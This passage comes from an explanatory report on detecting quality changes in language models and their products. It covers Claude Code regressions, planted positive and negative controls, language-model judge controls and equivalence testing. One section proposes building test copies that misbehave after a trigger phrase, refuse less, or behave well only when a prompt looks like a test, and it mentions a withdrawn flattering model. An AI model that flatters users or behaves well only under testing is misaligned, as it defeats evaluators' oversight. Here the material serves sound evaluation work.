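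Anthropic also developed evaluations that more reliably separate working implementations from broken ones. Engineers can test such an evaluation by checking whether it detects a known broken implementation, a method the next section describes. Anthropic did not publish the new evaluations' detection rates.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the models.

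| Change | Dates | Result of internal testing |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted from resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Bug not found |
| Limits on the length of Claude's messages | 16 to 20 April | No regression found |

Anthropic knew from its evaluations that lower reasoning effort would make results slightly worse, but it misjudged how much users would mind. It lowered the default because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen, and it explained the change to users in a notice. Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made it easier to change, but this is weak evidence that they were satisfied, since people often leave defaults alone.

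The evaluations missed the other two problems. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. A bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive.

The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the program. A benchmark that runs each task without a break never includes an idle hour, so adding more tasks would not have revealed the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

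The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

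The original evaluations may have left out the kind of task that got worse, or they may have been too small. Detecting a drop from 70% to 67% takes about 3,800 tasks per version if the versions are tested on separate tasks, or about 1,000 shared tasks if churn is 12%. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation that showed the drop or say how many tasks it included. The 3% figure may be too high because the company picked it from a larger set of results, though a chance result is less likely to appear in two models.

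Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more employees use exactly the same version as the public. It also promised to introduce changes more gradually if they might make Claude less capable.

An independent monitor didn't report a problem either. After Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, the company Marginlab built a tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 coding tasks a day. On 6 April 2026, while the lower effort setting and the caching bug were both active, StanAngeloff pointed out in the Hacker News discussion *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status was "Nominal". The table gives the tracker's thresholds for statistical significance, as reported in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, and the true drop that each would detect 80% of the time.

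| Tasks | Threshold for significance | True drop detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 points | 19.7 points |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 points | 6.9 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |

The length limits were in force for parts of only five days, so they affected at most 250 of the tracker's tasks. With 250 tasks, the tracker would have had about a 16% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. If it ran its tasks without long pauses, it could not have detected the caching bug.

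### Complaints as evidence

Users can notice problems that evaluations miss because they send far more requests and use a model in ways that evaluators didn't plan for. Many also do similar work every day, so they can compare today's answers with last week's. But people complain even when nothing has changed, and in both of Anthropic's cases the early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

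Suppose a million people use a model and about 5,000 complain in an ordinary week, with a standard deviation of 1,000. If a fault affects 0.8% of users and a quarter of them complain, the extra 2,000 complaints are only two standard deviations above average, so they might be normal variation. If the fault affected 16% of users, the 40,000 extra complaints would be obvious.

It is also hard to identify the cause from complaints. In the discussion that StanAngeloff started, one person repeated a rumour that Anthropic had compressed the model, another suspected that the novelty of a new model was wearing off, and several had noticed no change. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users while the caching bug was still active. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had initially pointed to changes it had already announced.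 Those changes explained some of the complaints, which probably made the bug easier to overlook.

User reports are more useful when they are systematic. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching code before editing it to editing first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes*. An agent can change the order in which it works and still complete most tasks, so statistics about how it works may reveal a problem that its pass rate doesn't show.

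Her finding that Claude was also reasoning less is harder to interpret. Cherny replied that a recent change had hidden reasoning from locally stored transcripts without reducing it, and that this had probably influenced her analysis. He also said that two real changes, including the lower effort setting, would have affected how much Claude reasoned. InfoQ concludes that the symptoms she reported closely match Anthropic's three causes, although the postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims.

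In autumn 2025, after weeks of complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a team spent a week looking for faults. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found several small problems but no single large one. For example, some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also evaluated every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards and found no regression.

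The user johnzfitch disputes that last result in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, and claims that version 0.43, released on 1 October 2025, introduced a regression that OpenAI's investigation missed. The user reported it in January 2026. If the claim is right, OpenAI's evaluations compared versions with and without the fault and found no loss of performance.

### Later incidents

Later incidents give only limited evidence of whether the changes Anthropic promised in 2025 worked. Those changes mainly concerned the servers that run its models, while the faults of March and April 2026 were in Claude Code and did not affect the API. The server evaluations may therefore have worked as intended without covering the part of the product that failed.

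A smaller fault in Claude Code lasted two days. Thariq, a member of the team, confirmed that it appeared on 26 January 2026 and that the team reversed the change on 28 January, as soon as they found it. He thanked users for reporting it, so the team may have responded quickly more because of those reports than because of better evaluations. In the same discussion, a co-author of the coding benchmark SWE-bench criticised a tracker that ran only 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the scores.

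Whether Anthropic reverted the length limits is also disputed. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who found instructions to be brief still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the limits. The user wrote a script to counteract those instructions and reported better results. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression is weak evidence without a controlled comparison.

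In July 2026, Thariq apologised for another change to Claude Code, this time to the tool that Claude uses to ask users questions. He had changed it because the questions were unexpectedly holding up long jobs, and feedback inside Anthropic had been good. After users objected, the company made the change optional, and he said it should have been optional and in the changelog from the start. Anthropic had promised in April to gradually introduce any change that might make Claude less capable, but that promise may not have covered a change to how Claude asks questions.

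## Testing the metric with known differences

Anthropic's internal tests of the limits on Claude's message length found no regression, although a broader set of evaluations later found one. A company can learn in advance what such tests can detect by running them on a version of the product it has deliberately made worse. If the tests find nothing wrong with that version, a clean result for a real update is only weak evidence that the update did no harm. An evaluator can check any comparison of two models this way.

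### Assay sensitivity

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new drug with an established one and patients do equally well on both. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* points out that this result can mean either that both drugs work or that both are useless. For example, if a trial compares two painkillers in patients whose pain would have gone away within a day anyway, everyone will recover even if one of the drugs has no effect.

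A trial has assay sensitivity if it can distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, requires assay sensitivity before a finding that a new drug is no worse than an old one can count as evidence that the new drug works.

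The most direct way to demonstrate assay sensitivity is to give a third group of patients a placebo. If the old drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect a difference. Without a placebo group, researchers must rely on outside evidence such as earlier trials, as *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* explains. The third group could instead receive a clearly inferior treatment. *Dose reduction and withdrawal strategy for TNF-inhibitors in psoriatic arthritis* describes a trial whose planners considered this but decided against it, partly because earlier studies had shown that their outcome measures could tell active treatment from placebo.

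Medical researchers frequently have to settle for indirect evidence because withholding treatment from patients is often unethical. But researchers can make a copy of a language model worse without harming anyone if the copy stays in the laboratory, and doing so usually takes few resources.

### How to plant a difference

A negative control is a comparison with no real difference, and a positive control is one with a known difference. An evaluator who is worried about wrong drug dosages could use both as follows:

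1. Compare the reference model with itself many times, to measure the noise floor and check the false positive rate.
2. Make altered sets of the reference model's answers, with wrong dosages in 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of them.
3. Ask a pharmacist to confirm that the planted errors really are errors.
4. Run every set through the whole pipeline many times, without telling the graders or analysts which sets she has altered.
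5. Plot the share of runs that report a difference against the share of wrong dosages. This is a detection curve.
6. Report the smallest difference that the pipeline detects at least 80% of the time, next to the result of the real comparison.

Suppose the pipeline uses a language model as a judge, which flags 80% of answers with wrong dosages and 2% of the others. If a share *p* of the altered answers contain wrong dosages, the judge will flag

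0.02 × (1 − p) + 0.8 × p = 0.02 + 0.78p

of them, compared with 0.02 of the original answers. The table gives the approximate power of a standard test of these two rates. The last column is for a second judge that knows nothing about dosages and flags 2% of all answers.

| Answers with wrong dosages | 500 answers per model | 2,000 answers per model | Second judge, any sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
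| 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 13% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% | 32% | 85% | 5% |
| 4% | 76% | Over 99% | 5% |
| 8% | 99% | Over 99% | 5% |

With 500 answers per model, the pipeline reliably detects wrong dosages if they appear in slightly more than 4% of answers, and with 2,000 answers per model, this threshold falls to just under 2%. With the second judge, no amount of additional data improves detection. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* makes the same distinction between a sample that is too small and a study that can't detect a real difference. The detection curves for these two problems look very different, even though both problems produce the same null result.

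The evaluator needs enough runs to estimate each point on the curve. If the true detection rate is 80%, an estimate from 20 runs has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and one from 200 runs has a standard error of about 3. She can collect a large pool of answers once and draw a random sample from it for each run, although she should also repeat the collection a few times to include variation between days and servers.

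Blinding matters because people look harder for errors when they expect to find them. The FDA guideline warns that knowing who received which treatment can influence what observers record and which statistical analysis researchers choose. The evaluator can hide the real comparison among the planted ones so that the analysts treat them all the same way.

Simulation can catch some problems before a researcher collects any data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies how narrow harmful training can make a model misbehave more broadly, simulated each main statistic once with no effect and once with a planted effect of known size, and checked that the statistic grew with the planted effect. Three of the simulations led the researchers to change the study's design.

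Comparing a model with itself can also show that the measurement is unstable. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) tested a model's honesty in a text adventure, where the game's software stores the true facts and can mark the answers. When the researchers repeated the same setup ten times, the verdicts varied on three of the four cases. Someone who ran each case once could have mistaken this variation for a difference between two models.

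A successful positive control doesn't show that a metric is sensitive enough if the planted difference is much larger than the one that matters. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of physiological responses to sound, found no effect in individual participants even though its positive controls worked. The researchers then calculated that, with 30 trials per person, the analysis could not have detected any plausible effect. They recommend basing this calculation on the noise in the actual measurements, since the sample size required under textbook assumptions can be wrong by a factor of ten.

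Some studies report a detection limit beside each null result. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which tests ways to help AI agents recover when their tools fail without warning, lists six control comparisons with observed differences of 0 to 2.6 percentage points. The smallest differences these comparisons could reliably detect were 17 to 23 points, so the paper warns readers not to treat the null results as evidence of equivalence. These limits come from power calculations, which show whether the samples were large enough. Checking whether the metric responds to the kind of change in question requires testing it on a deliberately introduced difference.

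### Errors planted in text

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an early set of such tests on automated text metrics. One of the metrics, MAUVE, compares a set of model-written texts with a set of human ones. It uses a language model to turn each text into an embedding, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and compares how the two sets are spread over the clusters. A score of 1 means the two distributions match, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap.

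He et al. took 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens and replaced ten consecutive tokens in each with random ones. They then compared the damaged paragraphs with 1,000 others, using embeddings from the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
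| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

With its default embedding model, GPT-2, MAUVE barely reacted to ten tokens of gibberish at the start of every paragraph, but its score collapsed when the same amount of gibberish came at the end. MAUVE takes its embedding from the last token, and GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby text, so the embedding contains little information about the beginning. A test with errors only at the end would have made the metric look extremely sensitive. A detection curve therefore applies only to the kind and position of error that the evaluator planted.

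Other metrics gave high scores to worthless text. UniEval, which prompts a language model to judge whether a summary is good, gave human-written summaries an average of 0.864 but gave 0.905 to a fixed sentence that described itself as a coherent and relevant summary and contained no information about the article. A metric based on how predictable a text is to GPT-2 scored random strings of common four-word phrases higher than real paragraphs. These models are old, and current metrics may not have the same faults, but planting errors is still a quick way to check.

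Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested metrics for synthetic data, such as artificial images or patient records. The six fidelity metrics measure how realistic the data are, and the six diversity metrics measure how much of the real data's variety they cover. Each test used simple artificial distributions with one known difference, such as a shifted mean or a missing cluster, and a program decided whether each metric responded correctly.

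All 12 metrics responded correctly to a simple shift in the mean, but each failed many other checks. The best, a fidelity metric called density, met 18 of the 30 criteria, and no other metric met half. None passed the main check for a large difference in one feature among many identical ones. Räisä and colleagues think this is because most of the metrics depend on ordinary geometric distance between data points, which combines all the features.

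Suppose each output has 1,000 independent features with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two outputs from the same model averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. If the candidate model shifts one feature by 5 standard deviations, the average squared distance between the two models' outputs is only 25 higher. Yet that feature alone is enough to identify which model produced an output more than 99% of the time. A distance metric could miss a single wrong number in a long medical answer for the same reason.

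The same approach works for statistics that compare models' internal activations. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) fitted a mapping from one model's activations to another's, then applied a random rotation that destroyed the correspondence. Linear CKA, a popular similarity score, did not change, because it compares the two sets of activations without using the mapping. A better test changed one model's activations, used the mapping to make the corresponding change in the other, and checked whether both models' outputs shifted in the same way. In experiments on small language models, this test rejected every broken mapping and accepted the genuine ones.

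### Translations spliced from different systems

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, introduced a known difference to test both human graders and automated metrics. Professional translators commonly score machine translations one segment (a sentence or paragraph) at a time, with the whole document on screen so they can consider context. The researchers created documents in which each segment came from a different translation system, so the style, terminology and names could change from one segment to the next. They then collected 18,420 judgments of English-to-Korean translations from ten professionals.

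Spliced documents averaged 86.9 out of 100 and coherent ones 86.1. In a paired comparison, the spliced versions scored about one point higher, but the researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences under three points as negligible. The professionals also marked about the same number of errors in both, 2.37 and 2.31 per segment. All 14 automated metrics failed to detect the splicing too. Six of them score each segment separately, so they could not detect it, but the other eight were supposed to take the whole document into account.

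To check whether the planted difference was too subtle to notice, the researchers showed three raters 102 pairs of passages and asked which passage in each pair read like the work of a single translator. The raters chose the coherent passage 87.3% of the time, so people can see the difference when asked about it directly. Under the usual procedure, graders mark errors and assign scores only within segments, and they have no obvious place to record that the segments don't fit together.

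This is strong evidence of a blind spot for one language pair and one kind of incoherence. It is less clear whether splicing affects how graders rank translation systems. The two rankings were similar, but the confidence interval for their agreement extended below the researchers' threshold. Kim and colleagues also didn't test subtler problems, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

### TinyChange and log-probability tracking

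The most systematic set of planted changes to language models is TinyChange, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* introduced. It produces 58 altered versions of a model in four ways:

- Ordinary fine-tuning, for between 1 and 512 steps on one conversation each.
- Fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights, for the same numbers of steps.
- Pruning, which removes between about 0.1% and 100% of the model's weights.
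- Adding random noise of various sizes to the weights.

The researchers applied TinyChange to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and used the resulting 290 altered versions to compare three methods of detecting changes in an API.

The first is their own method, log-probability tracking. It sends the prompt "x" several times and records the log-probabilities that the API returns for the most likely first tokens. The test statistic is

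S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

Suppose one token's average log-probability moves from −0.50 to −0.54 and another's moves from −1.20 to −1.12. Then S, the mean absolute change, is (0.04 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.06, and a permutation test can show whether this difference is more than noise.

The second method compares the models' accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions from MMLU, so gains on some questions can't cancel losses on others. The third is Gao and colleagues' MMD test with the Hamming kernel.

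The researchers scored each method by its AUC, which here is the probability that comparing the original model with an altered version gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself.

| Method | Overall AUC (95% interval) | Smallest pruning detected | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | 0.1% of weights, or less | $0.14 |
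| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | 6.25% | $332 |
| MMD | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | 50% | $146 |

"Detected" here means an AUC of at least 0.9. If the test statistic follows a bell curve with the same spread in both kinds of comparison, that corresponds to a power of only about 57% at a false positive rate of 5%. The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so it isn't certain that log probabilities are better overall. They are clearly much cheaper, but only 23% of working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

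All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning because it changed the weights so little. On the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The same number of training steps can therefore produce changes of very different sizes, which affects how to read any detection curve. An evaluator who cares about behaviour should measure planted differences by their effect on behaviour, such as the share of answers that become wrong.

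### Why MMD did well in one study and poorly in another

The MMD test had a median power of 77.4% in Gao and colleagues' own experiments. The *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* experiments used the same number of prompts, the same answer length and about the same number of answers per prompt, so a smaller sample doesn't explain the test's poor result there.

The main reason is probably that the planted changes differed. Many of Gao and colleagues' changes, such as watermarks and whole-model swaps, noticeably alter which common words appear. TinyChange includes many changes that barely affect the output, which lower the average. If a test could not detect half the changes and had an AUC of 0.84 on the other half, its overall AUC would be 0.67.

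Log probabilities also contain more information than sampled text. Suppose an update raises the probability of a token from 50% to 51%. An evaluator who sees only whether the model produced that token needs about 39,000 answers from each version to detect the change with 80% power. The token's log probability rises by about 0.02. If log probabilities vary between identical requests with a standard deviation of 0.02, an evaluator who can see them needs only about 16 answers from each version for the same power.

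Each group tested its own method on changes it had chosen, so neither result is a neutral ranking. The best version of the MMD test also did much better on TinyChange in the later study of border inputs, which suggests that the settings matter. An auditor who suspects that a provider has replaced the whole model can reasonably use MMD. Someone who needs to detect a slight update should test any of these methods on deliberately made slight updates before trusting it.

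### Suspected changes on live endpoints

The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in models with public weights. They asked four providers about some of the earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, it is unknown how many of the 37 were real.

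The number of missed changes is also unknown. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only when the test statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. This rule is much stricter than the one in the laboratory tests, so the laboratory AUC doesn't apply to it. The researchers flagged no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which may have been stable or may have changed too little to meet the rule. A provider could help settle this by making a few changes on secret dates and revealing the dates afterwards.

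Some detections may not matter to users. On one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text.

### Controls for language-model judges

Many comparisons use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. One negative control is to show the judge the same answer twice, which should result in a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, call any other verdict "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in darkness. As a positive control, they used pairs from the benchmark RewardBench 2, which labels one answer in each pair as better. They tested each judge on 102 tasks, with neutral instructions and with a stricter version.

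| Judge | Instructions | Preferred one of two identical answers | Chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 of 102 | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 of 102 | 87% |

Qwen2.5-32B passed the negative control perfectly with both sets of instructions, but the strict set made it much worse at finding the better answer, mostly because it called 67 ties in 204 comparisons instead of 1. A judge that always answered "tie" would also pass the negative control, but it would find no difference between any two models.

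In a separate experiment, Usami and colleagues varied the size of the difference by writing pairs of answers in which one met one to five more requirements than the other. When the difference was one requirement, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 94% of the time with the ordinary instructions but only 50% with the strict ones. Llama 3.1 8B chose the better answer 61% of the time when the difference was one requirement and 100% when it was five, so a test using only the largest difference would miss its errors on smaller ones.

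Identical answers are also a fairly easy negative control. Llama rated all 40 pairs of identical text as ties. But when two answers met the same number of requirements in different words, it almost always picked one of them, and in 58 of 60 pairs it picked the same position before and after the researchers swapped the answers. Evaluators therefore need negative controls that differ in wording but not in quality.

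A judge's average agreement with the labels can also hide a weakness on one type of task. On 485 further tasks, another judge with strict instructions agreed with the benchmark's labels 80% of the time overall, but only 38% on tasks about following precise instructions. If the candidate model had become worse at following instructions, this judge might well have missed it. Some of the labels may be wrong, and the researchers didn't check them independently.

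### Null results and positive controls

Precautions against false positives don't show that a study could have detected a real effect. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) asked whether language models write more similar programs when they receive a psychological theory as labelled instructions instead of connected prose. Panossian timestamped the full analysis plan before using a public source of random numbers to assign the formats. The results clearly did not support the main hypothesis. On one measure, the programs for a given theory could be matched up no better than chance.

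These precautions and the study's negative controls protect against false positives, but they don't show how large an effect the study could have missed. One other measure showed a statistically significant effect, so the procedure wasn't completely insensitive. A version of the theory with one statement reversed would make a simple positive control. If the measures failed to detect the reversal, their failure to detect an effect of format would be uninformative.

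In *Auditing Discovery Claims*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited a program that designs RNA molecules to fold into particular shapes. The program's own folding predictor accepted its designs for 43 of 60 shapes, but only 1 of the 60 satisfied all three predictors in the audit. The program might have exploited errors in its own predictor, or the audit might have been too strict for anything to pass. The researchers therefore ran a positive control by also testing design programs written by language models. At least one part of the audit could recognise better designs. On shapes that both kinds of program had apparently solved, a predictor that none of them had used confirmed 29% of the new programs' designs, compared with 9.5% of the original's.

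### Do planted differences resemble real ones?

A planted error may be easier to detect than a real one. If a script replaces "500 mg" with "7,341 mg", a classifier could detect the change because the number looks odd, but still miss a plausible error such as "5,000 mg". Räisä and colleagues faced the complaint that their artificial checks were too simple to show how metrics perform on real data. They replied that simple cases isolate one property and have known answers, and that a metric that fails on them is unlikely to work on harder cases.

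Testing a metric with a planted error gives better grounds for distrusting a metric that fails than for trusting one that passes. If a pipeline misses an obvious planted error, the evaluator has good reason to doubt that it would catch a subtle one of the same kind. If it catches the obvious error, she still has to make the test more realistic. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report changes to their own internal computation. Its method worked on a model that researchers had trained to make such reports, which shows that the method can detect a strong signal. The paper rightly doesn't treat this result as evidence about the eight other models it studied.

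A sham edit, which changes the text but not its meaning, can show whether the pipeline is detecting the error or just the editing. The evaluator could change "500 mg" to the equivalent "0.5 g" in some answers and to the incorrect "5,000 mg" in others. If the pipeline reports a difference in both cases, it may be detecting any change to the dosage text.

Real faults make even better positive controls. OpenAI could run its current evaluations on the flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025, and Anthropic could run its own on the server code that had the sampling faults. A company that keeps its withdrawn versions can collect real failures to test against. But the collection will include only faults that somebody eventually noticed, and these may be easier to detect than the rest.

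An evaluator can turn any bad version into graded differences by mixing its answers with the reference model's. If a share *s* of the answers comes from the bad version, then

total variation distance from the reference = s × (distance between the bad version and the reference)

The gap in any average shrinks in the same proportion. Mixing imitates a routing error well, because a few answers are much worse and the rest are unchanged. It imitates compression poorly, because compression slightly changes the probability of almost every answer. A human reader might spot one terrible answer in a hundred but miss a slight decline in all of them, so the evaluator should test both patterns.

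### What to plant for safety

For safety-relevant behaviour, the planted differences should be ones that would change the decision whether to release the model. The table lists some examples.

| Concern | Planted difference | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous factual errors | Plausible wrong dosages or missed drug interactions | Share of answers affected |
| Flattery | A hidden instruction to agree with the user | Strength of the instruction |
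| Weaker safeguards | Answers from a copy trained to refuse less | Share of harmful requests it answers |
| Rare triggers | A copy trained to misbehave after a certain phrase | How often the phrase appears in the test prompts |
| Recognising tests | A copy trained to behave well only when a prompt looks like a test | How obvious the signs of a test are |
| Faults in long tasks | An agent that loses part of its earlier reasoning | How much it loses, and when |

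Several of these involve training a model to misbehave, so the evaluator should keep the copies away from users and run any agents in an isolated environment. Harmless substitutes are sometimes enough. With a copy that adds a certain word after a trigger phrase, the evaluator can check whether the test prompts ever activate the trigger, but not whether a judge would recognise the harmful behaviour.

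The evaluator's own list will contain only problems she has thought of. To find others, she can ask a colleague to alter a copy of the model without telling her how, then run her usual comparison between the copy and the original. If the comparison finds no difference, the colleague can reveal the change, and she can add that kind of difference to her list.

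## Showing that two models are alike within a stated margin

Suppose the evaluator has shown with planted errors that her metric detects wrong dosages, and she then uses it and finds no difference between her two models. To claim that they are alike, she must first declare an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still count as alike. She then uses an equivalence test to check whether the real difference is smaller than that.

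An ordinary test assumes that two models are the same until the data show otherwise, so a small sample makes it easier to report no difference. An equivalence test instead assumes that the models differ by at least the margin. A small or noisy sample can't rule that out, so an evaluator who wants to claim equivalence has to collect enough data.

### Two one-sided tests

Donald Schuirmann of the US Food and Drug Administration made the case for the standard procedure in 1987, as a way to decide whether two versions of a drug deliver about the same amount to the bloodstream. Daniël Lakens later explained it to psychologists in *Equivalence Tests* (2017). For the accuracy of two models, it works as follows:

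1. Declare a margin, such as 2 percentage points.
2. Test whether the data rule out a loss of 2 points or more.
3. Test whether the data rule out a gain of 2 points or more.
4. Conclude that the models are equivalent only if both tests succeed at the 5% level.

Suppose both models answer the same 2,500 medical questions. The candidate scores 0.5 points lower, and churn (the share of items that only one model gets right) is 9%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.09 / 2,500), or 0.6 points. The observed difference is 2.5 standard errors from a loss of 2 points (p = 0.006) and 4.2 from a gain of 2 points (p < 0.0001), so the models pass the test for being alike within a 2-point margin.

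Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer more quickly. Here the interval runs from −1.5 to +0.5 points, which is inside ±2. With 250 questions and the same results, it would run from −3.6 to +2.6, and the test would not show that the models are alike within the margin. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate at one end. The overall false positive rate is still at most 5%, since the true difference can't be both a loss of 2 points and a gain of 2 points.

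Schuirmann compared this procedure with an older rule, which accepted two drugs as equivalent if their difference was not significant and the study had 80% power to detect a difference of 20%. Under the older rule, a very precise study would fail to show equivalence even if the difference was trivial, because that difference would be significant. Evaluators face the same problem if they call two models alike based on a null result and a power calculation.

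If the evaluator cares only about losses, she can skip the test for gains. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test.

### Four possible results

An evaluator can run a difference test and an equivalence test on the same data, which gives four possible results. Two recent studies provide examples of all four.

Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested ways to turn written rules for routing customer-service contacts into working software. They combined GPT-5.3-chat, a cheaper model that doesn't do extended reasoning, with a program that handled the most error-prone part of the job. They compared this system with stronger models that did the whole job from one long prompt. A language model judged the output for 635 rules, and the margin was 5 points.

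In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles in English and Korean. They compared each model's accuracy in the two languages, with a margin of 10 points.

The last column of the table shows how many of Singh's 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models had each result at a margin of 2 points. The published totals imply these counts.

| Difference test | Equivalence test | Example | Difference in points (90% interval) | Singh's comparisons |
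|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Passes | GPT-5.3-chat system against GPT-5.2 | +0.8 (−2.0 to +3.6) | 110 |
| Not significant | Fails | GPT-5.3-chat system against Claude Opus 4.6 | −3.5 (−6.4 to −0.5) | 1,207 |
| Significant | Fails | Best GPT-4.1 system against GPT-5.2 | −8.4 (−11.8 to −4.9) | 379 |
| Significant | Passes | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, English against Korean | +4.8 (about +2 to +8) | 11 |

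The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is inconclusive. Its 90% interval excludes zero, but the difference test, which corresponds to a wider 95% interval, gave a p-value of 0.067. About 71% of Singh's comparisons were also inconclusive, because there was not enough evidence to show a difference or to rule out a 2-point difference. An evaluator who saw only the difference test might have reported all of these as "no difference".

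Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that the difference is larger than the margin. Iyer and colleagues write that their test "rejects" GPT-4.1, but the interval for the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 ends at −4.9, just inside the 5-point margin. The data do show a gap of more than 5 points between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, where the whole interval, from −15.9 to −9.3, lies outside the margin.

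DeepSeek's accuracy probably does differ between the two languages, but by less than 10 points, so its result is not a contradiction. The evidence for a difference is weaker than its p-value of 0.01 suggests, because Choi and colleagues tested 12 models and did not correct the difference tests for multiple comparisons.

GPT-5.3-chat and GPT-5.2 passed, but the width of their interval implies churn of about 18%. The interval may be too narrow for a claim about routing rules in general, because it treats the 635 rules as independent, although a program generated them from templates in seven families.

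### How many items an equivalence test needs

Singh calculates the number of shared items as

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × churn / margin²

This assumes that the two models are equally accurate. For the GPTQ and AWQ versions of Qwen2.5-7B described earlier, churn on maths problems was 17.66%. With a margin of 2 points,

n = 6.18 × 0.1766 / 0.0004 ≈ 2,730 items

Halving the margin quadruples the number, to about 10,900.

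A sample size of 2,730 gives each one-sided test 80% power, but the models have to pass both tests. When the true difference is zero, each test fails 20% of the time and the two never fail together at this sample size, so the models pass both only 60% of the time, not the 80% Singh describes. For an 80% chance of passing both, the 0.84 in the formula should be 1.28, which raises the sample size to about 3,780. The original 2,730 is correct for a non-inferiority test.

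With Singh's 1,000 items and this much churn, the 90% interval from a single run extends about 2.2 points to either side of the observed difference. The models would therefore fail the equivalence test at a margin of 2 points even if their scores were identical. An evaluator needs about 1,200 items before a pass at that margin is possible.

The test needs many more items if the two models are not equally accurate. With a margin of 2 points, an 80% chance of passing takes about 10,900 items if the true difference is 1 point, and about 44,000 if it is 1.5 points. An evaluator who expects a small loss in accuracy should allow for it when choosing the number of items.

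The next table uses a margin of 2 points, a true difference of zero, and the median churn Singh found on each benchmark.

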